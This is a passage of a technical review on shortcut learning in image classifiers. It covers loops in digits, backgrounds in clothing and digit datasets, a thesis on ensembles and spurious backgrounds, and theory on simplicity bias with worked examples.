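By the causal criterion, holes are not spurious for distinguishing a 3 from an 8, because closing the two open bays of a 3 turns it into an 8. Holes are spurious for a 4, which can have an open or closed top, and for a 2, which can be written with or without a loop. A tiny gap in a 0 doesn't change the digit either, so being a 0 depends more on being nearly closed than on having a hole in the strict sense.

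A hole is a more stable cue than an empty centre. People almost everywhere write 0, 6, 8 and 9 with loops, although whether they close a 4 or loop a 2 varies. The link between an empty centre and the digit 0 depends on how the images were cropped and centred, and shifting them by a few pixels can break it.

The main argument against calling roundness spurious is that designers want a digit reader to use the shape of the digit, and the loop is part of that shape. Being round is part of what a 0 looks like, unlike a copyright tag in a photo of a horse, which has nothing to do with the animal. A classifier that ignored loops would read digits less accurately.

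The counterargument is that roundness can be part of the definition of a 0 without being enough to identify one. Sixes, nines, wheels and coffee stains also contain loops. Training a network only on 0s and 1s doesn't require it to learn more about a 0 than how it differs from a vertical stroke. Relying on roundness alone is then a shortcut if the designers expect the network to distinguish zeros from other marks on a page, but not if its inputs will always be well-centred zeros and ones.

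The first argument holds when a classifier uses roundness as one feature among several, and the second holds when it relies on roundness alone. The empty centre is easier to call a shortcut, because an ordinary 1 can also have an empty centre if it is shifted sideways.

### Tests with circles and altered loops

*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing a trained digit network on circles. The researchers drew 1,500 images for each of six shapes, including lines, circles and semicircles, then rotated and shifted the shapes and reduced them to MNIST's format. The circles had radii from 4 to 12 pixels and varied from narrow to wide.

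They then froze the weights of networks already trained on MNIST and fitted linear classifiers, called probes, to the outputs of the hidden layers, each to detect one shape. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of shapes found. A perfect probe has an F1 score of 1.

| Network | Circle | Semicircle |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.803 | 0.909 |
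| M3, a simple convolutional network | 0.896 | 0.943 |
| ResNet-8, a small residual network | 0.921 | 0.931 |
| VGG-16, first trained on photographs | 0.962 | 0.955 |
| Vision transformer | 0.766 | 0.886 |

All five networks contain usable information about circles, although they were trained without circle labels. In LeNet-5 and the transformer, the probes detected semicircles noticeably better than circles, as expected if these networks represented curved strokes more clearly than closure. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Dankworth and colleagues also count every circle as a semicircle, and high F1 scores are easier to reach for more common categories.

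A probe measures what information a layer contains, not how the network uses it, so the scores don't show whether LeNet-5 labels a plain circle 0, 6, 8 or 9. The researchers impose the paper's rule that a circle implies one of these four digits, and they warn that a network can comply with such rules without using the shapes to make its predictions. Low scores are also ambiguous. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, explain that a network may store examples of a concept in several separate clusters, which a linear probe can fail to separate from everything else. The round bodies of zeros and nines could be stored this way.

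*Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) removed parts of the contours of ten kinds of polygon. People readily complete such figures, but the accuracy of every network tested fell drastically once 10% of the contour was gone. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) had concluded that the object-recognition networks of the time used local relations between edges and had no access to the overall shape. By analogy, a small gap might sharply reduce a digit network's accuracy, whereas a gap at the top had no effect on the 3 by 3 classifier. Both studies used tasks other than digits, so neither shows which outcome is more likely for a digit network.

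Some much larger systems also have difficulty with closed loops. *MNIST-PRO* tested AI agents on identifying digits from successive partial views, a different task from classifying a whole image at once. For nearly all models, digits made of simple strokes were easiest, curved ones harder, and those with closed loops hardest. Gemini-3.7-Flash was an exception in one condition, identifying 57.5% of looped digits and 36.7% of curved ones when it kept only a written record of what it had seen.

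Mistakes on handwritten letters may be better evidence that a round body can outweigh a small mark, but they have other possible explanations. *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2025) reports that its network labelled 125 Gs as Q and 51 Qs as G, and attributes this to both letters having a rounded body and often differing only in a short cross-stroke or tail. However, the dataset puts capital and small letters in the same class, and a handwritten small g can look very much like a q to a person too. The network confused I and L even more often, with 187 and 221 errors, so small distinguishing marks cause trouble even without roundness.

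The letter O would be easy to test on a digit network, since *EMNIST* (2017) provides handwritten letters in the MNIST format. The dataset includes a letters-only version partly because classifiers confused letters with digits. But an O labelled 0 would prove little, since people often need context to tell the two apart. The network also assigns one of its ten labels to every image. When 3Blue1Brown fed random noise to its small network, the network confidently classified it as a 5. A test with circles would therefore need other non-digits for comparison, such as squares and open arcs of the same size and brightness.

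Altering real digits avoids the problem of images with no correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) edited MNIST digits until people and networks disagreed about the label. Networks made robust to adversarial perturbations were more vulnerable to these edits than ordinary networks were. Digit networks can therefore be insensitive to changes that matter to people, but the edits were not specific to loops.

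None of these experiments measures how often a digit network calls a circle a 0, or how its output changes when only the loop of a digit opens. It is therefore plausible, but not established by measurement, that digit networks use roundness as a shortcut. *Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2018) provides tools that could help test this. It enlarges each digit fourfold, traces the middle of its strokes, and can then thicken, swell or fracture them before shrinking the image again. Researchers could use these fractures to cut a short piece out of the loop of a 9 and, in a second copy, an equally long piece out of its tail. Both cuts would remove the same amount of ink, but only the first would open the loop. If the first cut lowered the score for 9 much more than the second over many images, and the difference persisted when the cuts were made at different points around the loop, that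 would be evidence that the network relies on the loop being closed.

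## Background as a cue for clothing

In experiments on clothing images, "background" has two meanings. In the original Fashion-MNIST, it is the empty black area around the garment. In some altered versions, it is a photograph that researchers placed behind the garment. A classifier that relies on the photograph may be ignoring the garment altogether, whereas the black area shows the garment's shape because the two share an edge.

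### An empty background has the shape of the garment

Let m be 1 for a pixel that belongs to the garment and 0 for a blank pixel, so 1 − m marks the blank background. Each map determines the other, so a rule about the pattern of the background is also a rule about the garment's silhouette.

A front view of trousers usually has a dark gap between the legs, where a dress has cloth. Suppose a classifier uses the brightness x of one pixel in that gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, and predicts "trousers" when 1 − 2x is positive. If we write the pixel's darkness as d = 1 − x, the same score is 2d − 1. We can say that an empty gap counts in favour of trousers or that cloth there counts against them, and both descriptions give the same score for every image.

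Cutting a garment out of an image leaves a garment-shaped hole, which makes it hard to give a network the background alone. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) put Fashion-MNIST garments on photographs. When they removed a garment during training, they covered the hole with a circle to avoid this problem.

Some evidence suggests that clothing classifiers use the gap between trouser legs. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, trained a generator of clothing images with adjustable properties such as sleeve length and waist size. They searched for a similar image that had something added, ideally with nothing removed, and that a classifier labelled differently. One pair of trousers became a dress, and they explained the original label by the missing connection between the legs. But the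 generator can alter other parts of a garment at the same time, so filling the gap may not have been the only change that mattered.

Most of the images can be classified from little more than their outlines. *Ultrafast single-channel machine vision based on neuro-inspired photonic computing* (2023) converted Fashion-MNIST to pure black and white, which removes much of the detail inside a garment but can leave some dark stripes or prints. A simulated network still classified 81% of the images correctly. The paper's optical hardware reached 70.8%, mainly because it confused shirts with T-shirts, pullovers and coats. The test had only 250 images, so these percentages could easily be off by five points.

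*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) similarly concludes that the contour is more useful than fine detail. Its network compares each image with 15 typical examples it has learned. It reached 89.95% accuracy, although those examples had fewer stripes, collars and textures than real images. But the network had to redraw the examples from a compressed description, which may have blurred the detail whether or not it was useful.

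### When blank space can be a shortcut

If the pattern of the blank area is just the item's outline, a classifier that uses it seems to be using the intended feature. The labels support this. Xiao and colleagues took them from Zalando's "silhouette code", which the company's fashion experts assign to each product by hand and a separate team reviews. Xiao and colleagues do not explain the rules behind the code, but its name suggests that the experts considered shape, among other things.

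The blank area also contains information that has little to do with the garment. The longer side always spans 28 pixels, so a garment twice as tall as it is wide fills 28 rows and 14 columns, with seven blank columns on each side. These margins reflect the garment's proportions only because every product was cropped and centred the same way. If the same garment appeared at half the size, every margin would be wider, but the correct label would stay the same.

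The criteria of causation, stability and intention therefore have to be applied to particular parts of the background.

| Cue | Would changing it change the correct label? | Is its link to the label stable? | Do designers want the classifier to use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between trouser legs | Yes, if cloth fills the gap | Yes, in front views with the legs apart | Yes, as part of the shape |
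| Width of the blank margins | No, if only the cropping changes | Only with the same cropping and centring | No |
| Photograph behind the garment | No | Only while the same pairing holds | No |

The added photograph is the clearest shortcut because it is spurious by all three criteria: a coat pictured in front of a frog is still a coat, the pairing between photographs and garments exists only because a researcher created it, and a clothing classifier isn't meant to recognise frogs. Snow behind ski jackets in a shop's own photographs would be a more natural link, but it would still be a shortcut for the same reason as water behind waterbirds.

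Relying on blank space is only sometimes a shortcut. A classifier can use the gap between trouser legs as part of the garment's whole outline, which is a way of recognising its shape. But a classifier that checks a fixed pixel in the gap depends on how the trousers were posed and centred, and could fail if the legs touch or the image shifts sideways. The single pixel that separated trousers from sneakers with 99% accuracy worked only because every image had the same layout. Even relying on that pixel isn't a shortcut if the classifier will only receive front views prepared by Zalando's method.

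### A sandal labelled as an ankle boot

Zeng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-loop model explanation via verbatim boundary identification in generated neighborhoods*, suspected that blank space led their convolutional network to label one sandal as an ankle boot. The network classified 92.5% of the Fashion-MNIST test images correctly. To investigate the error, they generated similar images and checked which received the same wrong label.

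They used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses each clothing image into 20 numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers back into an image. Small changes to the numbers usually change the image only slightly, so a researcher can make neighbours of an image this way.

One version of the method connects the misclassified item to real examples. It searches the dataset for the correctly named class, here sandals, and picks the item whose code is closest to that of the misclassified sandal. It does the same for ankle boots. Closeness is the sum of the absolute differences between the 20 numbers. The method then moves between two codes in equal steps. With a and b for the codes at the two ends, the images in between come from decoding

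z(t) = (1 − t) · a + t · b,

with t increasing from 0 to 1. The original classifier labels every generated image, and the researchers colour the images by label to show where the prediction changes.

For the sandal, the generated images changed smoothly from sandals to ankle boots, and the predicted label flipped partway. If the path runs from an ordinary sandal through the misclassified one to a real boot, the flip should come before the misclassified sandal, because the network already labels it a boot. Zeng and colleagues compared the images around the flip by eye and circled the areas that seemed responsible. They suggested that the network is likely to label a boot-shaped image an ankle boot if those areas are blank. They also gave a simpler explanation, that some sandals have boot-like heels.

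The generated images don't show which of these explanations is correct. Suppose the heel gets higher and an area beside it gets emptier at the same rate as t increases. A classifier that responds only to the heel and one that responds only to the empty area could both change their prediction at t = 0.5, and the sequence of coloured images would be identical. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that moving through the codes of a standard autoencoder usually changes several things at once. They add that the decoder loses some details of the original image, which on a sandal could include thin straps.

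Even the direction of the effect is hard to interpret. Luss and colleagues said that a different network recognised a sandal because the shoe was open, and adding material changed the label to "boot". Blank areas favoured "sandal" in that case but "ankle boot" for the misclassified sandal. Both can be true if the blank areas are in different places, since a dark pixel may be an opening in the shoe or empty space outside it. Some attribution maps also give every black pixel a score of zero, so they would not help locate the responsible area.

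One could test this directly by filling only the circled areas of the original sandal with grey in one copy, and equally large blank areas elsewhere in a second copy. If only the first edit changed the label back to "sandal", the suspicion would be much stronger. Without such a test, it is a plausible guess about one image. Even if confirmed, it wouldn't be a clear example of a shortcut, because openings and heels are part of a shoe's shape.

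### Digits on photographs

An added background is easier to study because researchers can change it without changing the object. The bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), from Delft University of Technology, added backgrounds to digits instead of clothes. Hidayat enlarged the canvas of each MNIST digit to 32 by 32 pixels, laid the digit over a colour photograph from CIFAR-10, and turned every pixel under it black. The result was a black digit on a photographic background.

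Each digit from 0 to 9 had its own set of N photographs, and no photograph belonged to two digits. With N = 8, the zeros appeared on eight photographs, the ones on eight others, and so on, for a total of 80. A network could therefore get every training label right by memorising which photographs went with which digit. This gets harder as N grows, from ten photographs to memorise at N = 1 to 640 at N = 64. Hidayat ignored what the photographs showed when assigning them to digits, so one digit's set could mix animals and vehicles, and a network had to recognise individual photographs rather than a type of scene.

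The main network was similar to LeNet-5, with about 62,000 trainable numbers. An in-distribution test kept each digit on its own photographs, and accuracy there remained high. Hidayat also used two shifted tests:

- The seen-shuffle test uses the training photographs but swaps the sets between digits, so a 3 might appear on a photograph that always accompanied a 7 in training. Most of these are cue-conflict images, in which the digit and the photograph point to different labels.
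- The unseen-background test uses photographs that never appeared in training. The network can't look up a digit for them, but their unfamiliar patterns may confuse it for other reasons.

The table shows accuracies for a single network and for an ensemble that averages the predicted probabilities of eight networks trained separately from different random starting weights.

| Photographs per digit | Test | One network | Eight networks |
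|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Seen-shuffle | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | Unseen-background | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| 8 | Seen-shuffle | 71.3% | 88.4% |

At N = 4, the networks did worse on familiar photographs with the wrong digit than on unfamiliar ones, as expected if they had memorised the photographs. At N = 32 and above, a single network scored over 91% on the seen-shuffle test. With that many photographs, the digit's shape was the more practical cue.

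Hidayat checked whether the digits were hard to read in this format by training the same network on them without photographs. It scored about 94% even at N = 1, so the low scores with photographs come mostly from the backgrounds, not the black stencils.

At N = 8, using eight networks gives an improvement of 17.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8), most of which appears with just two. The benefit probably comes from averaging, since each member trains in the same way as the single network and there is no reason to expect the average member to rely less on the background. Suppose the image shows a 3 on a photograph that belongs to 7. One network gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 3 a probability of 0.4, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Their average is 0.4 for 7 and 0.6 for 3, so the ensemble is right even though one member followed the background.

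### What the background-follow rate counts

A network could also fail the seen-shuffle test by misreading the digits, so Hidayat measured the background-follow rate, the share of test images whose predicted digit was the one paired with the photograph in training. At small N it was close to 100%. At N = 8 it was 26.9% for a single network and 16.3% for the ensemble.

It is tempting to read this rate as the share of mistakes that the background caused, but it cannot be that. The ensemble classified 88.4% of the images correctly, so it was wrong on 11.6%, yet it followed the background on 16.3%. Some of the followed backgrounds must have belonged to the correct digit. Let y be the true digit, b the digit that the photograph accompanied in training and p the prediction. Every image with p = b either has p = b = y, and is correct, or is an error. This gives

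P(p = b = y) ≥ 16.3% − 11.6% = 4.7%.

So on at least 4.7% of the test images, the photograph still matched the digit and the ensemble predicted that digit. Reshuffling the sets at random can easily leave a digit with its own photographs. If every reshuffling is equally likely, one digit in ten keeps its own set on average. In that case, a network that read every digit perfectly and ignored the photographs would still have a background-follow rate of 10%.

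This affects how to interpret the fall from 26.9% to 16.3%. Suppose that exactly 10% of the images kept a matching photograph and that the networks got all of those right. Subtracting that 10% from each rate, the single network would have followed a misleading photograph on 16.9% of all test images and the ensemble on 6.3%. That is a drop of more than 60%, compared with about 40% in the raw rates. These cases would make up roughly 59% of the single network's errors and 54% of the ensemble's. The figures are only illustrations, since the thesis doesn't report how many photographs still matched.

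The rate can also miss some effects of the background. Hidayat notes that a network may use background features without predicting the photograph's digit. For instance, a dark branch in the photograph might make a 1 look like a 4, even if that photograph accompanied 7 in training. This mistake would not count as following the background, even though the background caused it.

A clearer version of the seen-shuffle test would never pair a digit with its own photographs. Every prediction that followed the background would then be an error, and dividing the follow rate by the error rate would give the share of errors that match the photograph's digit. Some matches would still happen by chance, because a network that misclassifies a digit has to predict one of the other nine.

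### Loss and network size

The accuracy of 71.3% depends on the loss that Hidayat used in training. Most of the experiments used mean-squared error, which averages the squared differences between the network's ten outputs and their targets, 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. With cross-entropy, accuracy at N = 8 was 33.1 points lower for one network and 51.1 points lower for an ensemble of eight. Both were then about 37% or 38% accurate, so the ensemble had no advantage at this setting. The largest improvement from an ensemble trained with cross-entropy was 5.3 points, at N = 16. At N = 64, cross-entropy was 2.7 points better than mean-squared error.

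The comparison shows that two networks with the same design and the same images can differ greatly in how much they rely on the background. It doesn't show that cross-entropy always leads to more reliance on the background. Hidayat trained with the same unusually large step size for both losses, and a fixed step size can affect them very differently. Tuning each loss separately might narrow the gap.

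Larger networks relied on the photographs more, but not in proportion to their size. Hidayat compared LeNet with two wide residual networks, which have many more layers, and trained all three with mean-squared error. The accuracies below are for single networks on the seen-shuffle test at N = 8.

| Network | Trainable numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | about 62,000 | 71.3% |
| WRN-16-1 | about 175,000 | 13.0% |
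| WRN-28-1 | about 369,000 | 26.6% |

An accuracy of 13.0% is close to what a network would get by always relying on the photograph, if about a tenth of the photographs still match. Hidayat's explanation is that a larger network can memorise more photographs and so keep using them at higher N. But the largest of the three networks did better than the middle one, so the number of weights can't be the whole explanation. LeNet also differs from the other two in design.

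The thesis excluded residual networks that scored below 90% on the in-distribution test, which could distort such a comparison. This hardly matters at N = 8, where the filter removed none of the 20 smaller residual networks and only one of the ten larger ones. At N = 64 it removed half of the smaller ones, so those results are less reliable.

The digit's colour also affects accuracy on unseen backgrounds. In *Masking your problems away*, a thesis from the same student project, Nouwens (2026) trained LeNet-5 with cross-entropy on similar images and tested it on unseen photographs. With one training photograph per digit, accuracy was 15%, barely better than guessing. With 64, it was almost as high as on the in-distribution test. With 32, networks trained on black or white digits reached only about 80%, while those trained on magenta digits came close to in-distribution accuracy. The colour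 did not change how strongly the photographs were linked to the labels, but magenta is rare in CIFAR-10 photographs, so a magenta digit is easier to separate from the scene behind it.

### From digits to clothing

Applying Hidayat's results to clothing is an inference. A network trained on garments could memorise a small set of photographs just as easily, so it is reasonable to expect the same kind of shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues did find that stronger links between garments and backgrounds lowered accuracy once the backgrounds were random. But the effects may differ considerably in size, and some differences between digits and garments suggest a larger effect for clothing while others suggest a smaller one.

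A coat covers much more of the image than a thin digit does, so less of the photograph behind it is visible. Garments also have grey shades and textures inside their outlines, whereas Hidayat's digits were plain black. Both differences could make the object easier to use and the photograph harder to recognise. But shirts, coats and pullovers are much harder to tell apart than most digits, so a network that can't separate them reliably by shape has more to gain from a photograph that predicts the class.

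The results also don't carry over to the original Fashion-MNIST, where the background contains no photograph to memorise. To find out how much a classifier relies on margins and gaps in those images, researchers would have to move or edit the garments. They could, for example, shift a pair of trousers sideways to test the margins, or fill the gap between the legs and ask people whether the result still looks like trousers.

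## Why training settles on the easier cue

Hidayat's networks relied on the background photographs when there were few of them and on the digit's shape when there were many, although the photographs predicted the training labels perfectly in both cases. Whether a network uses a cue therefore depends both on how well the cue predicts the label and on how easily the network can learn it.

### Predictivity and availability

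Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, gave the two properties separate names. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the label in the training data. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the cue has a positive or negative value z, then

predictivity = P(the sign of z equals the label).

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. It has no single formula, so the researchers varied it in two ways. They amplified a cue by multiplying its values, which resembles repeating it across many pixels. They also passed a cue through layers of random nonlinear functions, which keeps the information but makes it harder to recover.

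In the main experiments, each input was a list of 100 numbers that mixed two cues. The core cue had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut was no more predictive but was more amplified. Since neither cue was perfect, even the statistically best classifier would use both to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did, and called the difference the shortcut bias.

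When two cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. Adding layers increased this bias in a test where the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification. Linear models showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce it.

In the paper's theory, the output of a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a × μ, where a is the cue's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, measured in standard deviations of the cue. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 0.85 corresponds to μ = 1.04, so the weaker cue needs only about 1.24 times the amplification of the stronger one to dominate. The derivation assumes very little spread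 within each class and approximates the network's behaviour, so 1.24 is not a threshold to expect in practice.

Size has a similar effect in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on pictures containing a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape indicating the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even if the square's colour was more predictive. In photographs of birds on land or water, enlarging the bird, cutting out patches of the background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on cue-conflict images. A network may therefore rely on the background partly because it covers more pixels than the object.

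### Simplicity bias and the space of solutions

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to produce simple rules before complex ones, or instead of them. It usually helps, because a network that fits a simple pattern first is less likely to memorise noise. This is one explanation for why networks with far more weights than training images still do well on new images. But the bias causes problems when the simplest rule that fits the training images is a shortcut.

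*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested which cue a network relies on when all are equally predictive. Each image showed a triangle, square or ellipse on a black background, and the shapes varied in size, orientation and colour. In the training images, all four cues indicated the same label, out of three possible labels. The test images combined the cues freely, so a blue triangle might have the colour of one class and the shape of another.

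The researchers trained three kinds of network: a fully connected one, a ResNet with 20 layers, and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and compares them. In all three, the predicted label matched the colour almost 100% of the time. The fully connected network and the transformer matched every other cue only a third of the time, which is the chance level. The ResNet also matched size, shape and orientation slightly more often than chance. The ranking of cues hardly varied over ten runs with different starting weights, and when the researchers left colour out, size ranked first.

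In one explanation, each possible setting of the network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Many of these settings classify the training images perfectly, and each of those relies on some cue, such as colour. Training is more likely to end at a setting that relies on colour if such settings fill more of the space than those that rely on other cues.

To compare how much of the weight space each cue's solutions occupy, the researchers first trained a ResNet to rely on one cue, using images in which the cues varied independently and only that cue determined the label. They then shifted its weights by a random amount and retrained it on images in which every cue predicted the label. Networks that started from a colour solution returned to colour even after large shifts. Those that started from shape, size or orientation moved towards colour as the shifts grew. The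 researchers also traced a path through the weight space from a colour solution to an orientation solution, along which the training loss stayed near zero. Most of the networks on that path relied on colour, and the switch to orientation came only close to the orientation end.

Colour solutions may be more common because colour takes fewer weights to learn. Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn each cue with under 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation was still out of reach with 273,000. They connect this to a theoretical bound on the probability that randomly chosen weights produce a function f:

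p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. Longer descriptions make a function exponentially less likely.

The argument has two weak points. First, nobody can compute K(f) exactly, and counting a ResNet's weights measures what is simple for a ResNet, which is close to measuring availability. Second, the bound describes weights drawn at random, whereas training changes them step by step. The results on shifted weights suggest that random draws and training are related in this case, but a calculation with only two weights shows more directly how training steps favour one cue.

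### A logistic regression with two cues

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. The intended feature equals y, and the shortcut equals 3y, so both are perfectly predictive but the shortcut is three times as large. A logistic regression computes

score = w₁ × (intended feature) + w₂ × (shortcut)

and predicts the sign of the score. Its loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−y × score)). Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its cue, so w₂ grows three times as fast as w₁.

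If both weights start at zero, they reach some values c and 3c. For an example with label +1, the score is

c × 1 + 3c × 3 = 10c.

The shortcut supplies 9c of the 10c score, or 90%. A larger cue gains a larger weight, and that weight then multiplies a larger value, so the cue's size counts twice. Reversing the shortcut while keeping the intended feature the same changes the score to c − 9c = −8c, which flips the prediction. More training increases c and makes the classifier more confident, but the shortcut's share stays at 90%.

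This result is compatible with the low bias that Hermann and colleagues found in linear models, because their cues were imperfect. Imperfect cues leave one best set of weights, and a linear model can reach it however the cues are scaled. With two perfect cues, many sets of weights classify everything correctly, and which one the model reaches depends on how quickly it learns each cue.

If the shortcut points the wrong way in 5% of the examples while the intended feature stays perfect, the exceptions at first cancel part of the push on the shortcut's weight. For every 1 that w₁ gains, w₂ gains 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7. An ordinary example's score is then proportional to 1 + 8.1, with 89% still coming from the shortcut. An exception's score is proportional to 1 − 8.1, which is negative, so the classifier gets it wrong.

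Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a general version of this for wide networks early in training. With α for the share of ordinary examples, the exceptions start out on the wrong side if

(strength of the shortcut) × (2α − 1) > strength of the intended feature.

Feature strength here means how fast training picks up a cue, regardless of how often the cue is right. Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave its exact definition open, and some earlier definitions mixed it with predictivity. In the two-cue example, strength is the square of a cue's size, so the condition is 9 × 0.9 > 1. It would hold until exceptions made up four ninths (about 44%) of the data. When Fazla and Hashemi trained a 50-layer ResNet on the bird photographs, the background alone produced confident outputs much earlier in training than the bird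 alone did.

The table shows the two-cue classifier as it trains on all the examples at once, with a step size of 1. The last two columns give the score multiplied by the label, so a negative number is an error.

| Steps | Intended weight | Shortcut weight | Ordinary example | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 4.55 | −3.55 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 3.64 | −2.14 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 3.38 | −1.17 |
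| 23 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 3.71 | 0.03 |

After the first step, the classifier is nearly certain about the ordinary examples, so those examples have little further effect. The exceptions are only 5% of the data, but they now supply 83% of the total pull on the intended weight. That pull raises w₁ and lowers w₂ until the exceptions are classified correctly at step 23. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that the same mechanism operates in networks, with the exceptions dominating the gradient once the shortcut can help no further, and that capable models can overcome their simplicity bias.

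Very long training brings the weights ever closer to the direction of the maximum-margin solution. This is the smallest set of weights, by the sum of their squares, that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For the ordinary examples and the exceptions, that means

w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1.

Adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which gives the shortcut no weight. Training approaches this ratio slowly, because w₂ levels off near 0.49 while w₁ keeps growing at a decreasing rate. After 1,000 steps, the shortcut still supplies roughly a fifth of an ordinary example's score.

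### Memorising the exceptions

A real image contains many more than two cues, including details that occur in no other training image. A network can use these details to memorise the exceptions and keep using the shortcut for everything else. We can add this possibility to the example by giving each training image a unique mark with a value of 10. The maximum-margin solution then depends on the number of exceptions, even if their share stays at 5%.

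| Training images | Exceptions | From the intended feature | From the shortcut | Score of a new exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.21 | 0.64 | −0.42 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

The third and fourth columns show what each cue contributes to an ordinary image's score. With five exceptions, memorising them takes less total weight than building up the intended feature's weight. The classifier then gets every training image right but misclassifies a new exception, because it has no weight on that image's private mark. With 5,000 exceptions, giving each its own weight would take far more total weight than putting one weight on the intended feature. The value of 10 is arbitrary, and with a smaller value the change would happen at smaller dataset sizes.

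Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, found a similar change in networks trained on coloured MNIST digits. The task was to tell small digits from large ones. The digit's colour was a simple, unreliable cue and its shape a complex, reliable one. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × (bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained),

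where N is the number of training images. Suppose a colour rule takes 500 bits and leaves 0.6 bits per label, while a shape rule takes 5,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The colour rule is cheaper up to N = 4,500 / 0.5 = 9,000 images, and the shape rule is cheaper beyond that. With very few images, the cheapest option can be to memorise the labels.

The researchers estimated these quantities for many versions of the task and predicted the training-set size at which networks would change cues. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. When the colour was less reliable, networks changed cues at smaller training-set sizes, as the formula implies. The networks changed gradually, whereas the theory predicts a complete switch from one cue to another. The theory also measures a cue's complexity by how much data a network needs to learn it, so it can't be used to predict which cue will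 count as simple without first training networks.

More data did not always help. In a second version, the images carried a small watermark, drawn from a bank of patterns, that predicted the label better than the digit did. Networks relied on the digit's shape when the training set was of intermediate size, and switched to the watermark once they had enough images to learn its patterns. With a larger bank, the switch took more images.

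A shortcut may also keep a network from learning the intended feature by slowing that learning down. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. In their task, the correct label depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, are different. Neither input alone predicts the label, so no linear classifier can solve the task. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a share λ of the examples.

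Early in training, the weights on the third input grow exponentially. Once the ordinary examples have large margins, they contribute little to the gradient, and the intended feature nearly stops growing. If exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions. This happens even when there is enough data to have learned the task without the shortcut.

With more exceptions, simulated networks did learn the intended feature in the end. They kept the shortcut too, in a separate group of units. In a simplified model with one hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the intended feature grows at the rate

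2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ) / λ).

The intended feature grows at a rate of 0.28 when 5% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so cutting the exceptions to a fifth slows its growth to about a third. This result has not yet been proved for a full network with a fixed share of exceptions.

### Small and large networks

A network too small to learn the intended feature can only use simpler cues. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) uses this limitation to test for shortcuts. The researchers trained a linear classifier and ResNet-56, a 56-layer convolutional network, on MNIST digits whose colours were correlated with their labels. The ResNet scored 99.9% on new digits coloured the same way and 38.4% on ordinary digits. The linear classifier scored only 2.9 percentage points lower than the ResNet on the coloured digits. If a very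 simple model does almost as well as a deep one, the data may contain a shortcut.

This warning can be stronger or weaker. On the original MNIST digits, a linear classifier is only about seven points behind LeNet-5, but that isn't proof of a shortcut, because a task can also be simple. In a second test, Dagaev and colleagues gave small photographs of objects a texture that indicated the class. The simple model scored 70.1% and the deep one 88.0%, which they call relatively close, although the gap is much wider than for the digits. Without the texture, the scores fell to 8.5% and 41.4%.

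They also checked whether a small network could identify which images contain a shortcut. For each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, they added a short red line to 30% of the images in one class and a blue line to 30% in the other. They gave every training image a weight of 1 minus the probability that a trained network assigned to its correct label, so that easy images got low weights. The weights from a small network with one convolutional layer separated images with lines from those without in 91.5% of cases. The weights from a ResNet-56 did so in 70.0%, the same as always answering "no line". The ResNet had learned nearly all the images, so its confidence no longer distinguished those that had been easy.

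These tests show that small networks are good at finding shortcuts, but they don't settle whether larger ones rely on them less. The evidence on that conflicts:

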